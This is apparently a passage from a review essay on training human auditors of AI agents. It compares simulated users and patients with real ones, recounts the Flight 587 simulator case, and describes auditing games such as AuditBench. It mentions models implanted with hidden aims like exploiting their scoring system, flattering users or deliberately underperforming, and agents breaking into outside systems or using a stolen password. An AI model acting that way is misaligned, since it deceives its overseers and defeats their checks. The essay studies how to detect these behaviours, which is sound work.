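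Making the model's choice of words more random seems to help less. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why the usual randomness settings often fail to produce useful variety. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is designed to increase variety, and 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the evidence for min-p was already weak, so its failure does not rule out other methods.

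Asking a model for one long list may work better than making many separate requests, because the model can see what it has already written. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o listed answers to simple questions that had many possible answers. Its coverage was 48 per cent when allowed up to 10 answers, 93 per cent with up to 100, and only 94 per cent with up to 1,000. Another technique is verbalized sampling, in which the model gives each answer a probability so that the user can pick some of the less likely ones. It did slightly worse than the plain list for GPT-4o and slightly better for a small Llama model.

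An instructor can also pick each scenario's kind of failure from a taxonomy (an organised list of such kinds) instead of leaving the choice to the generator. Splitting 200 scenarios evenly among 20 kinds gives ten of each, however often the model would otherwise choose rewritten tests. This controls the proportions but cannot supply a kind that is missing from the taxonomy. If the same model wrote the taxonomy, the taxonomy will leave out the same kinds that the model's scenarios did. Varying the software, setting or wording improves practice on known kinds but does not add new ones either.

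Human contributions can help fill the list. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes SAGA, a system that combines programmers' insights with a model's reasoning, and reports that it produces better sets of software tests.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Kinds of failure can also come from a record of a model's right and wrong answers. In a 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues used software to group a model's errors and describe each group in words, then taught people the descriptions. This improved people's accuracy when they classified images with a model's help, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) considers three possible explanations for the lack of improvement on exam questions: the errors followed no pattern,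 the software described the patterns badly, or accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

They began by defining which patterns are worth teaching. Let W be all the questions the model gets wrong, C all those it gets right, and G a group of questions with something in common, such as algebra. Vertical bars mean "the number of", and ∩ means "that are also in":

coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

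Suppose a model gets 30 questions wrong, 12 of them in algebra, and gets 8 algebra questions right. Algebra then has a coverage of 12/30, or 40 per cent, and an error ratio of 12/8, or 1.5. The coverage of a whole practice set is the share of all errors that fit at least one of its patterns. A pattern needs both high coverage and a high error ratio to be useful. "Hard questions" might cover nearly every error, but it would also include many questions the model gets right.

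Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least one in three wrong. Two groups covered 36.7 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on the health questions in MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice test, and five groups covered 37.6 per cent of its errors on a set of school mathematics problems. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one mathematics group qualified, and it covered 11.2 per cent of errors.

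A course built on that threshold would leave out most of GPT-4o's errors. The problem grows as models improve, because more of their failures then occur in the kinds of task they usually handle well. The agents that broke into outside systems are an extreme case. Stringham and colleagues accept that the threshold should be lower for rare failures or high stakes. Neither formula accounts for how much damage a failure does, so an organisation has to weigh that separately.

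Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automated methods could rediscover these known patterns. Another model scored how well each description matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the test. The method used by Mozannar and colleagues, which groups similar questions first, never scored above 3.25. Stringham and colleagues judged that a description scoring 4 is generally detailed enough, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important and may mislead.

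All of these methods start from answers already marked wrong, so they can't find a failure if the test contains no example of it or the answer key marks it as correct. An auditor's practice set has the same limitation when the generator supplies both the cases and the key.

Finally, in a teaching study, 20 people each saw 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses that Mozannar and colleagues had generated, practised with feedback, and answered the same 20 questions again. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009).

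The results for individual subjects were much less even:

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| No taught pattern applies | 0% | 63% |

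The sharp falls probably came from participants applying what they had learned too widely. They had learned that the model was good at questions "related to sociology", and they seem to have counted moral scenarios among them. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the teaching and only 3 times afterwards, although the model did fail on these questions. An auditor who made this mistake would miss failures. Participants had also learned that the model was bad at mathematics, and apparently extended this to machine learning and statistics, where they now expected failures that did not happen. In an audit, these would be false alarms.

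The operators at Three Mile Island had also applied a rule in conditions where it didn't hold. The drop on moral scenarios was 52 points, far more than the seven-point drop that cancelled the benefit of practice in the joint-miss example. These results rest on a small number of answers about an old model, but they suggest that a course can worsen performance on kinds of failure it never mentions. Clearer descriptions, with examples of what falls just outside each pattern, might prevent some of this, though the study did not test them.

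On questions that matched no taught pattern, participants were marked correct for recognising that none of the descriptions applied, which they could hardly do before they had seen any. The rise from 0 to 63 per cent on these questions therefore does not show that they could predict kinds of failure they had not been taught. These questions may also account for much of the main result. If they made up five of each participant's 20, as the study's description suggests, a rise of 63 percentage points on them would lift the overall score by about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it.

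The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same questions twice. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, because a pilot with paid online workers had produced too many careless or confused answers. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and its weaknesses in basic mathematics are a poor guide to where current models fail. Participants judged from the question alone whether a model was likely to go wrong, whereas an auditor examines what the model did.

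### Estimating what two lists both omit

An organisation can roughly estimate how many failure kinds its list leaves out by comparing it with a second list. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. For failure kinds, the estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number of kinds that appear on both.

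Suppose a generator lists 60 kinds of failure and a team of incident investigators, working separately, lists 40, with 30 kinds on both lists. The generator's list then includes three-quarters of the kinds on the investigators' list. If it also includes three-quarters of all kinds of failure, there are 60 × 40 / 30 = 80 kinds in total. The two lists together contain 70, so about 10 are on neither. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about ten in either direction.

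Now suppose the second list comes from a related model, a sibling of the generator:

| Source of the second list | Kinds on both lists | Different kinds listed | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigators | 30 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Sibling model | 38 | 62 | 63 | 1 |

If there really are 80 kinds of failure, the list is missing 18, although the second result suggests that it is almost complete. The models agree because they describe the same failures, and the calculation treats that agreement as evidence that the list is complete. The estimate also looks more precise, with a margin of error of about three kinds instead of ten.

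The error has the same source as the extra joint misses. Let a(x) be the chance that the first source lists kind x, b(x) the chance that the second does, and N the true number of kinds. This time the averages count every kind equally. The expected number of kinds on both lists is

N × (E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b))

and the method assumes that the covariance is zero. If both sources tend to name the same obvious kinds and forget the same obscure ones, the covariance is positive, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. In the sibling example, with 80 real kinds, a covariance of 0.10 is enough to reduce the estimate to 63.

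Some failures are obvious to everyone, so positive covariance is likely even between a model and a person, and it is safer to read the result as a minimum. A kind of failure that neither source could think of does not affect the overlap, so calculating from the overlap cannot reveal it.

Parikh's census gives a reason to expect more overlap between models from the same family, which shared particular rare answers more often than their general habits would predict. The effect was too small to show up in any single pair. People seem to make a better second source than another model. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), programs written by different models tended to fail on the same test cases, while people's programs often failed on others. Pairing a model's program with a person's improved reliability by factors of about 2, 8 and 15 on three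 programming problems. Changing the randomness of the model's output made no difference. These results are about faulty programs, though, and a person's list of failures could still overlap heavily with a model's.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same kind of failure. "Deletes a log file" and "conceals evidence" could be one kind or two. If the person comparing the lists treats five more pairs as matches, the overlap in the first example rises from 30 to 35, the estimated total falls from 80 to 69, and the number missing falls from 10 to about 4. The matching rules should therefore be set before anyone compares the lists, and preferably not by either model that wrote a list.

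Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing kinds of failure. Ten missing kinds could account for 1 per cent of real failures or 40 per cent, and finding out which requires a sample of real failures.

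## Simulated people and systems that behave unlike real ones

A practice set can include the right kind of failure and still mislead trainees if the simulation behaves differently from the real thing. The simulator that trained Three Mile Island's operators could not show the crucial readings. In 2001 an airline pilot flew into wake turbulence, the swirling air behind another aircraft. His simulator sessions had covered it but made it far more violent than it usually is for a large airliner. A language model playing a person or an AI agent can distort behaviour in a similar way.

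### The crash of Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 left New York for Santo Domingo. The plane, an Airbus A300-600, took off about 1 minute and 40 seconds after a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747. The first officer, who was flying, had asked the captain before take-off whether he was happy with the distance between the two aircraft.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), Flight 587 met the 747's wake twice. The first encounter was minor. At the second, 15 seconds later, the plane was already banking 23 degrees to the left, and the wake would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. A small turn of the control wheel could have corrected that. Instead the first officer turned the wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. The rudder is the hinged panel on the tail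 fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots rarely use it in flight except to land in a crosswind or to cope with a failed engine.

The plane swung and rolled hard to the right. The first officer reversed his controls, and for 6.5 seconds he kept pressing the pedals fully one way and then the other. The plane flew more and more sideways until the load on the tail fin reached about twice its certified limit, and the fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground.

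The NTSB's calculations attributed these swings entirely to the first officer's use of the rudder pedals, not to the wake. If he had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin broke, the plane would have steadied itself.

### What the exercise could teach a pilot

The first officer had taken his airline's upset-recovery training in the simulator four times between 1997 and 2000. An upset is a flight condition far outside the normal range, such as an extreme bank. American Airlines had developed the course after a review of accidents from 1987 to 1996 found that loss of control was the leading cause. One exercise was meant to let pilots practice recovering from a bank of more than 90 degrees.

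Instructors told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, in some sessions a 747, and gave the usual warnings about its wake. After light bumps, the simulator rolled the plane about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure the plane rolled that far, the software disabled the wheel and rudder until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed, then restored them over 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know that the software did this, and instructors told them to react quickly.

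In reports of wake encounters by large airliners from 1988 to 1999, pilots usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60, but a pilot trained in the simulator could easily conclude that a wake can flip an A300. He could also conclude that large control movements have little effect at first, because in the simulator they had none. The simulator also could not reproduce the sideways force that a large rudder movement causes in a real plane, and its pedals felt wrong. At 240 knots, about the speed of Flight 587, they should have stopped at 7.9 degrees, but in a later test they moved between 10.3 and 18.9.

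For that test, the NTSB had six pilots repeat the exercise with different recovery methods, ranging from a partial turn of the wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every method. A pilot who used far too much rudder would therefore see about the same result as one who used none, and would have no reason to change.

Flight 587 began much like the simulator exercise, with a take-off behind a 747 and a slight roll to the left, followed by a violent roll to the right. In the exercise, the wake was supposed to cause the second roll, but on the real flight the first officer's own control inputs caused it. He may have blamed the wake and countered the roll with full opposite rudder.

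The NTSB concluded only that the exercise could have given the first officer "an unrealistic and exaggerated view" of the effects of wake turbulence, led him to associate wakes with aggressive recovery techniques, and encouraged habits that would have surprising effects in a real plane. It gave the probable cause as the loss of the tail fin under loads created by his "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It said that the design of the rudder system and elements of the airline's training programme contributed to those inputs. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), the staff's draft had listed the training before the rudder. The board reversed the order, and two members voted against the change.

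The rudder design mattered because the A300-600's pedals become more sensitive as the plane speeds up. At 240 knots, a pedal reached its stop after about 30 per cent of the movement needed on the ground, and the pedals took less force to push than those of any other airliner the investigators compared. The first officer may have intended only a small correction. He also tended to overreact to wakes. On an earlier Boeing 727 flight, he had responded to one with alternating full rudder, and the captain had cautioned him against such large inputs.

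The NTSB defines negative training as training that leaves people performing worse on the real task than if they had not trained at all. The crash does not prove that negative training took place, because nobody can know how this pilot would have flown without the exercise. An organisation that trains many auditors could test for negative training by comparing trained and untrained groups.

People had raised concerns about the course years before the crash. In 1997 a senior technical manager at the airline wrote that its simulators did not accurately reproduce how the plane behaved when its wings met the air at a steep angle, and were very likely to give pilots false confidence. Boeing, Airbus and the US aviation regulator jointly called the course excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. The airline replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first, and it added warnings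 to a training video. It kept using the wake exercise until after the crash.

The airline also had some technical grounds for confidence, because its engineers had kept the simulated rolls within the range of valid data and had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic figures. But the exercise still misrepresented the wake and included controls that secretly did nothing. Reviewers of AI-generated scenarios could make a similar mistake if they check that the software, the dialogue and the agent's commands are realistic, but not whether the events would follow from one another.

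Language models make it especially easy to force a scene towards a fixed outcome. Suppose a trainee questions a simulated agent about missing files, and the instructor has told the model to deny everything until the third question. A sharp first question gets the same denial as a vague one. The trainee may learn that persistence matters more than asking good questions, which is true only of this script.

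### When a simpler simulation is safer

After the crash, American Airlines changed the exercise so that there is no longer a heavy jet ahead of the simulated plane. The instructor now puts the plane into an extreme position, freezes it, discusses the situation with the pilot, and then lets the pilot recover.

The NTSB went further and concluded that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, may be more appropriate for teaching pilots about upsets, with "less danger of introducing incorrect information". Some trainers had pointed out that advanced simulators are accurate only within a fairly narrow range and cannot reproduce the forces of a violent upset. A moving cockpit can therefore give pilots false sensations that a screen display would not. Other trainers preferred to have pilots close their eyes while the instructor created the upset, which avoids inventing a cause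 for it. The NTSB did not base its finding on an experiment comparing these methods, and it asked the regulator to study the question.

The same reasoning favours caution with vivid AI simulations that nobody has checked against real behaviour. An instructor with a two-line incident report could give trainees just those two lines. If she asks a model to expand them into a full transcript, the model must invent the agent's reasoning, the timing of each step and the user's reactions. Trainees may learn from these invented details too, and will find them more convincing if they are well written.

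However, trainees cannot learn to find one bad action among 1,900 by reading a two-line summary. Plain summaries are better for introducing a kind of failure, while long real records are better for practising the search. If only an invented transcript is available, the instructor can at least tell trainees which parts come from a real incident.

### How simulated users differ from people

Many practice transcripts need a customer for the agent to deal with, and a language model can play that part too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes airline bookings and handles shop orders. They had 451 people play the customers, following written instructions, and rate the agent afterwards. Then they had 31 language models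 play the same customers with the same agent.

Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four of these compare behaviour: communication style, the way customers give information, the way they ask for clarification, and their reactions when something goes wrong. Each score is itself an average over several habits. If M is the simulator's figure for a habit and H is the figure for people, then

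agreement = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal figures give 100, and a figure twice as high as the other gives 67. GPT-4o shows how the formula works:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| include a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| change the plan or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

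The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that models and people give the agent. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Simulated customers mostly made the agent's job easier. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.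 An auditor who practises on the simulated conversations would see fewer of the failures that start with a vague request or an impatient reply.

The simulators' feedback was also more positive. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its average score for how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. If a model writes both sides of a practice transcript, the customer may seem satisfied with service that would have annoyed a real one, and an auditor could learn to trust that satisfaction.

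Automatic scoring did not solve this problem. τ-bench marks a task as successful if the database ends in the expected state. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that this rule marked as failures. They judged 33 per cent of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes, sometimes because company policy had rightly prevented the agent from doing what they wanted. Participants could not check everything in the database either, so their verdicts are not fully reliable. But a rule that checks only the final state would also pass an agent that used a stolen password to complete its task.

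### Why a more capable model may not be a better actor

Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how faithfully it simulates people, except in the GPT series, where scores on the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and the later Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Four models that developers had specially trained to imitate people or simulate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Newer models than these are now available, but an instructor can't assume that they are better at playing people.

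Telling the model to act more like a person did not work well either. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13 per cent of its messages, compared with 7 per cent before and 6 per cent for people. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A different prompt might do better, but an instructor who corrects the distortions they have noticed can evidently create others.

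The human data also has weaknesses. The participants were paid volunteers in the United States playing a part, and customers with their own money at stake may be less patient. The study identified most habits by matching words and phrases, which can misclassify a message. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations, and the study kept only those that passed. In a trial of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The human benchmark may therefore omit real behaviour that a model rejects as unusual.

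*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people who had sought help from an AI assistant for their own purposes. The researchers took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers compared the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated users. On their scale, 0 means the two sets of users have the same mix of behaviours.

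Comparing real users with other real users gave scores of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, scored 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. A simple statistical classifier could also tell real users from simulated ones from the descriptions alone, with 91 to nearly 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the simulator.

This method also separates behaviour simulators leave out from behaviour they add. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and pointing out errors. It seldom produced the terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders that real users send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they seldom express.

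Auditors can learn false clues from behaviour that a generator invents. In a hypothetical case, agents apologise in 90 per cent of the generator's misbehaving transcripts but in only 20 per cent of real misbehaving transcripts. A trainee who relies on apologies would catch 90 per cent of failures during training but only 20 per cent in her real work, even if the practice set contained every kind of failure. If well-behaved agents also apologise, she would raise false alarms as well.

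Using several simulators helps only if they behave differently, and many do not. In 30 per cent of the comparisons between two simulators, the distance between them was below 0.10, much smaller than the distance between any simulator and real users. Randomly choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each coding conversation reduced the distance from real users from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which have similar habits, gave a worse result than using Gemma alone.

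The two studies differ on which simulators are realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' study, but it scored 14 points below the best in Zhou and colleagues'. HumanLM-opinion, a small, specially trained model, came last of 31 in the customer-service study and almost tied for first on coding in the other. The tasks and measures differed, so both results may be right, but a good score in one setting doesn't guarantee realism in another. Each measure can also miss things. For example, Mehri and colleagues' study would not count a difference that the describing model did not mention.

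Both studies examined simulated users, but an auditor mainly judges the agent. A model might play another AI agent better than it plays a person, because an agent's text is closer to its own. It might also act out a stereotype of a misbehaving machine that schemes openly and confesses at the end. Neither study tested these possibilities. Researchers can avoid some of the acting by altering a model so that it really misbehaves, as the next section explains.

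### AI patients and human actors

Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients, and some now use language models in the same role. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the patient's part in 21 conversations between clinicians and actors about respiratory complaints. At each turn, the model received a profile of the patient and the question the actor had answered.

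The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 and an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, nearly 90. All ten models produced fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors, and their answers were closer in meaning to the question just asked. Students who practise with these models may get less experience of recognising a symptom that someone mentions in passing. The models were compared with actors rather than real patients, so the comparison may miss distortions that actors and models share.

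Even so, practice with imperfect AI patients can be useful. *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students* (Dang, Luong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 67 third-year students at a university in Vietnam, who were learning to ask patients about symptoms, past illnesses and other relevant facts. The researchers randomly assigned four existing classes to practise with either AI patients or actors. In the final practical examination, students who had practised with AI averaged 6.5 out of 10 and those who had practised with actors averaged 6.3, from examiners who did not know which group a student belonged to.

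This small difference does not prove that the two methods are equally good. The researchers had set out to test whether AI patients were better, and they tested for equivalence only afterwards. Scores varied more than twice as much as they had assumed when choosing the sample size. If the students are treated as independent, the result is compatible with AI practice being about 0.6 points worse or 1.0 better. But the students came from only four classes, so differences between classes could have hidden or created an effect.

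In *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI patients as an addition to normal teaching at Xiangya Hospital in China. Student volunteers received one case a week on a mobile app, 11 in all, and could repeat them as often as they liked. The researchers matched 40 of these students with 40 who had received only the normal teaching. In the final examination, the students who had used the app averaged 87.7 out of 100 and the others averaged 83.7, a difference of 4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 7.4).

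This examination was a fairly demanding test of transfer. Human actors played patients with coronary heart disease, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or an overactive thyroid, none of which had appeared in the practice cases. The students had therefore learned something they could use with new patients, possibly a general routine for asking questions, since every medical history covers similar topics.

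But the Xiangya students chose whether to use the app, and the matching could not account for their motivation. The matching also relied on a starting test in which AI played the patients and marked the answers. The comparison group had no extra practice, so extra sessions with actors might have helped just as much. Within the app group, the amount of practice did not independently predict the final score. In an exploratory analysis, students with high starting scores seemed to benefit most, by about 6 points compared with 3 for the others.

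### Who wrote the cases and who judged the students

In both medical trials, the AI mainly played a part that people had prepared and checked:

| | Dang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Research team, with medical education specialists | Based on a textbook and reviewed by eight course instructors |
| Patient during practice | AI | AI |
| Feedback during practice | AI platform | AI, using a structured scoring guide |
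| Final examination | Independent faculty examiners | Human actors and two examiners per student |

The trials therefore support using AI to play a role more than using it to write the scenarios. Educators could still add an illness that the model failed to generate, and examiners could still mark a student down for a bad habit that the model had rewarded in practice. An auditor's training has neither safeguard if one model chooses the failures, writes the answer key and sets the final test. The Xiangya trial also gives some support to AI feedback, but it tested the feedback and the practice together. A trial with trainee counsellors, covered in a later section, gives more direct evidence on feedback.

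Neither trial tested whether students picked up the AI patients' blind spots. The researchers compared total scores and, at Xiangya, separate scores for content and communication. A student could improve overall and still stop asking about something that the AI patients never mentioned. To detect that, the researchers would have had to compare the questions each student failed to ask with the AI patients' weaknesses.

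Taking a patient's history is much like questioning an AI agent, because the doctor and the auditor both start with incomplete information, choose what to ask next and have to notice when an answer doesn't fit. Both can practise this with a convincing actor, and instructors can give the actor the hidden facts in advance. The Xiangya result suggests that trainees can learn a general method of questioning from a simulated partner and use it on new cases.

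Unlike a doctor interviewing a patient, an auditor often reads a finished transcript and can't ask the agent anything. Patients usually want the doctor to find out what is wrong, while an agent's written reasoning may hide or excuse what it did. The students at Xiangya also knew that every patient in the examination had something to find, but most of the transcripts an auditor reads may be clean, and she has to avoid false alarms.

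Medical teachers also have a well-established list of questions to ask when taking a patient's history, and examiners can mark students against it. Auditors have no comparable list for AI agents, whose failures are less familiar and change with each new model. An AI actor can follow a case that an expert has written, but the expert has to know which cases to write.

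## Whether practice on planted faults carries over to real ones

An instructor who plants a fault in a transcript knows what the trainee should find. Instructors can rarely be as certain about natural failures; Anthropic, for example, changed its mind about its own incidents. An instructor can also decide how well to hide a planted fault and how often to repeat it in new settings.

Planted faults may differ in kind from natural ones and take a different skill to find. Planting can also leave traces, and trainees may learn to recognise those instead of the fault. For instance, a model asked to add an act of sabotage to an ordinary transcript might write it in a slightly more formal style than the rest.

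### Auditing games

In an auditing game, players look for a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 in which three of four teams discovered the model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The fourth team could only chat with the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. Sheshadri and colleagues, who summarise this result, also mention a game in which players could not expose deliberately underperforming models by chatting alone.

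Because people can play each game only once, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor for AuditBench. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions of each. The behaviours include always flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a second model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour.

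The agent's success rate varied greatly with how the researchers had implanted a behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, others from conversations that demonstrated it. In the easiest group, which had learned from documents, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged across its tools. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and was more resistant to questioning, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

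Tools that helped with easy models often failed with hard ones. The best tool made a model continue raw text instead of answering questions, while another model supplied varied openings. With this tool, the agent succeeded 58 per cent of the time overall, compared with 35.5 per cent using ordinary chat, and more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Human auditors who practised only on the easy group might likewise learn to rely on a method that later wastes their time, although they may notice sooner than Haiku 4.5 that a tool isn't helping.

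One result looks a little like inherited blind spots. Some of the agents could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had held with the model using 106 prepared scenarios. These agents became better at detecting a model that gives in to users who are wrong, finding it in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but worse at detecting one that withholds information to protect animals, finding it in 37 instead of 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of those runs they used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which other agents almost never raised. The choice of scenarios had changed which behaviours the agents found. However, they used Petri's summaries during the audit rather than training on them beforehand, and nobody has repeated the comparison with people.

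The game also differs from a real audit in its scoring. Every model has an implanted fault, and an agent that guesses wrong nine times still gets full credit if its tenth guess is right, so the results include no false-alarm rate. The underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, also has faults that nobody implanted, and agents get no credit for reporting them. Marking trainees this way would teach them to disregard natural failures.

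### Traces of the implant

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show why. They compared the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) of 33 models trained on narrow subjects with those of the original models. The differences reflected the training subject even when the models read the first few words of unrelated web pages. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

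An AI investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether more realistic training makes a behaviour harder to detect. They gave 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any discussion of military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools for reading activations still did much better on some models than on others. Quirks were often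 hardest to read when the researchers had blended them into the model's original training data, or when a model had picked them up from another model's answers. No other training method made quirks consistently easier or harder to read across all the quirks and tools. The models had only about a billion parameters each, far fewer than leading models.

Most auditors read transcripts, not activations, but text can also contain signs that a fault was planted. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) points out that software which plants bugs in programs may use variable names that no programmer would choose, or add steps that don't fit the rest of the code. Developers can then tune their bug-finding tools to these oddities, which raises test scores without helping the tools find real bugs. Instructors could check for such signs by cutting the planted faults out of the transcripts and asking someone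 to sort what is left into altered and unaltered. If that person does better than chance, trainees can probably learn to do the same.

### How planted bugs compare with real ones

Software engineers have long debated whether artificial bugs can stand in for real ones. They usually create an artificial bug by changing one small thing in a working program, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and call the changed program a mutant. Real bugs are hard to collect and reproduce. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to recreate known faults in AI software that succeeded with only 52 per cent of them.

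The evidence on mutants is mixed. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites one study that found carefully selected mutants are a good guide to how well a set of tests will catch real faults, and another that concluded mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when engineers are deciding which tests to run first. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) found that the usual kinds of mutant do not represent real bugs, mainly because they never add new blocks of code or calls to other parts of the program. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), mutants are a valid substitute in many settings but may include too many simple mistakes in arithmetic and logic.

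These findings are compatible. Thorough tests tend to catch more faults of every kind, so tests that catch many mutants may also catch many real bugs, even if the mutants look nothing like the bugs. This correlation is enough for ranking tests. Resemblance matters more for trainees, because they learn what a fault looks like from the examples.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted bugs, called mutants, with real ones. Twelve AI models reviewed 42 computer chip designs written as code. Each design had one version with a mutant and another with a real bug, which a language model had made when it tried to write the design. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6 per cent) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8 per cent). Mahmud suggests that this may be because a mutant changes a single visible symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that the model generated to look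 right.

The reviewers in this test were models, and people may find different bugs hard. But people who audit AI also look for faults in work that a model produced to look right. A trainee's score on simple planted faults could therefore overstate how many real ones she will catch.

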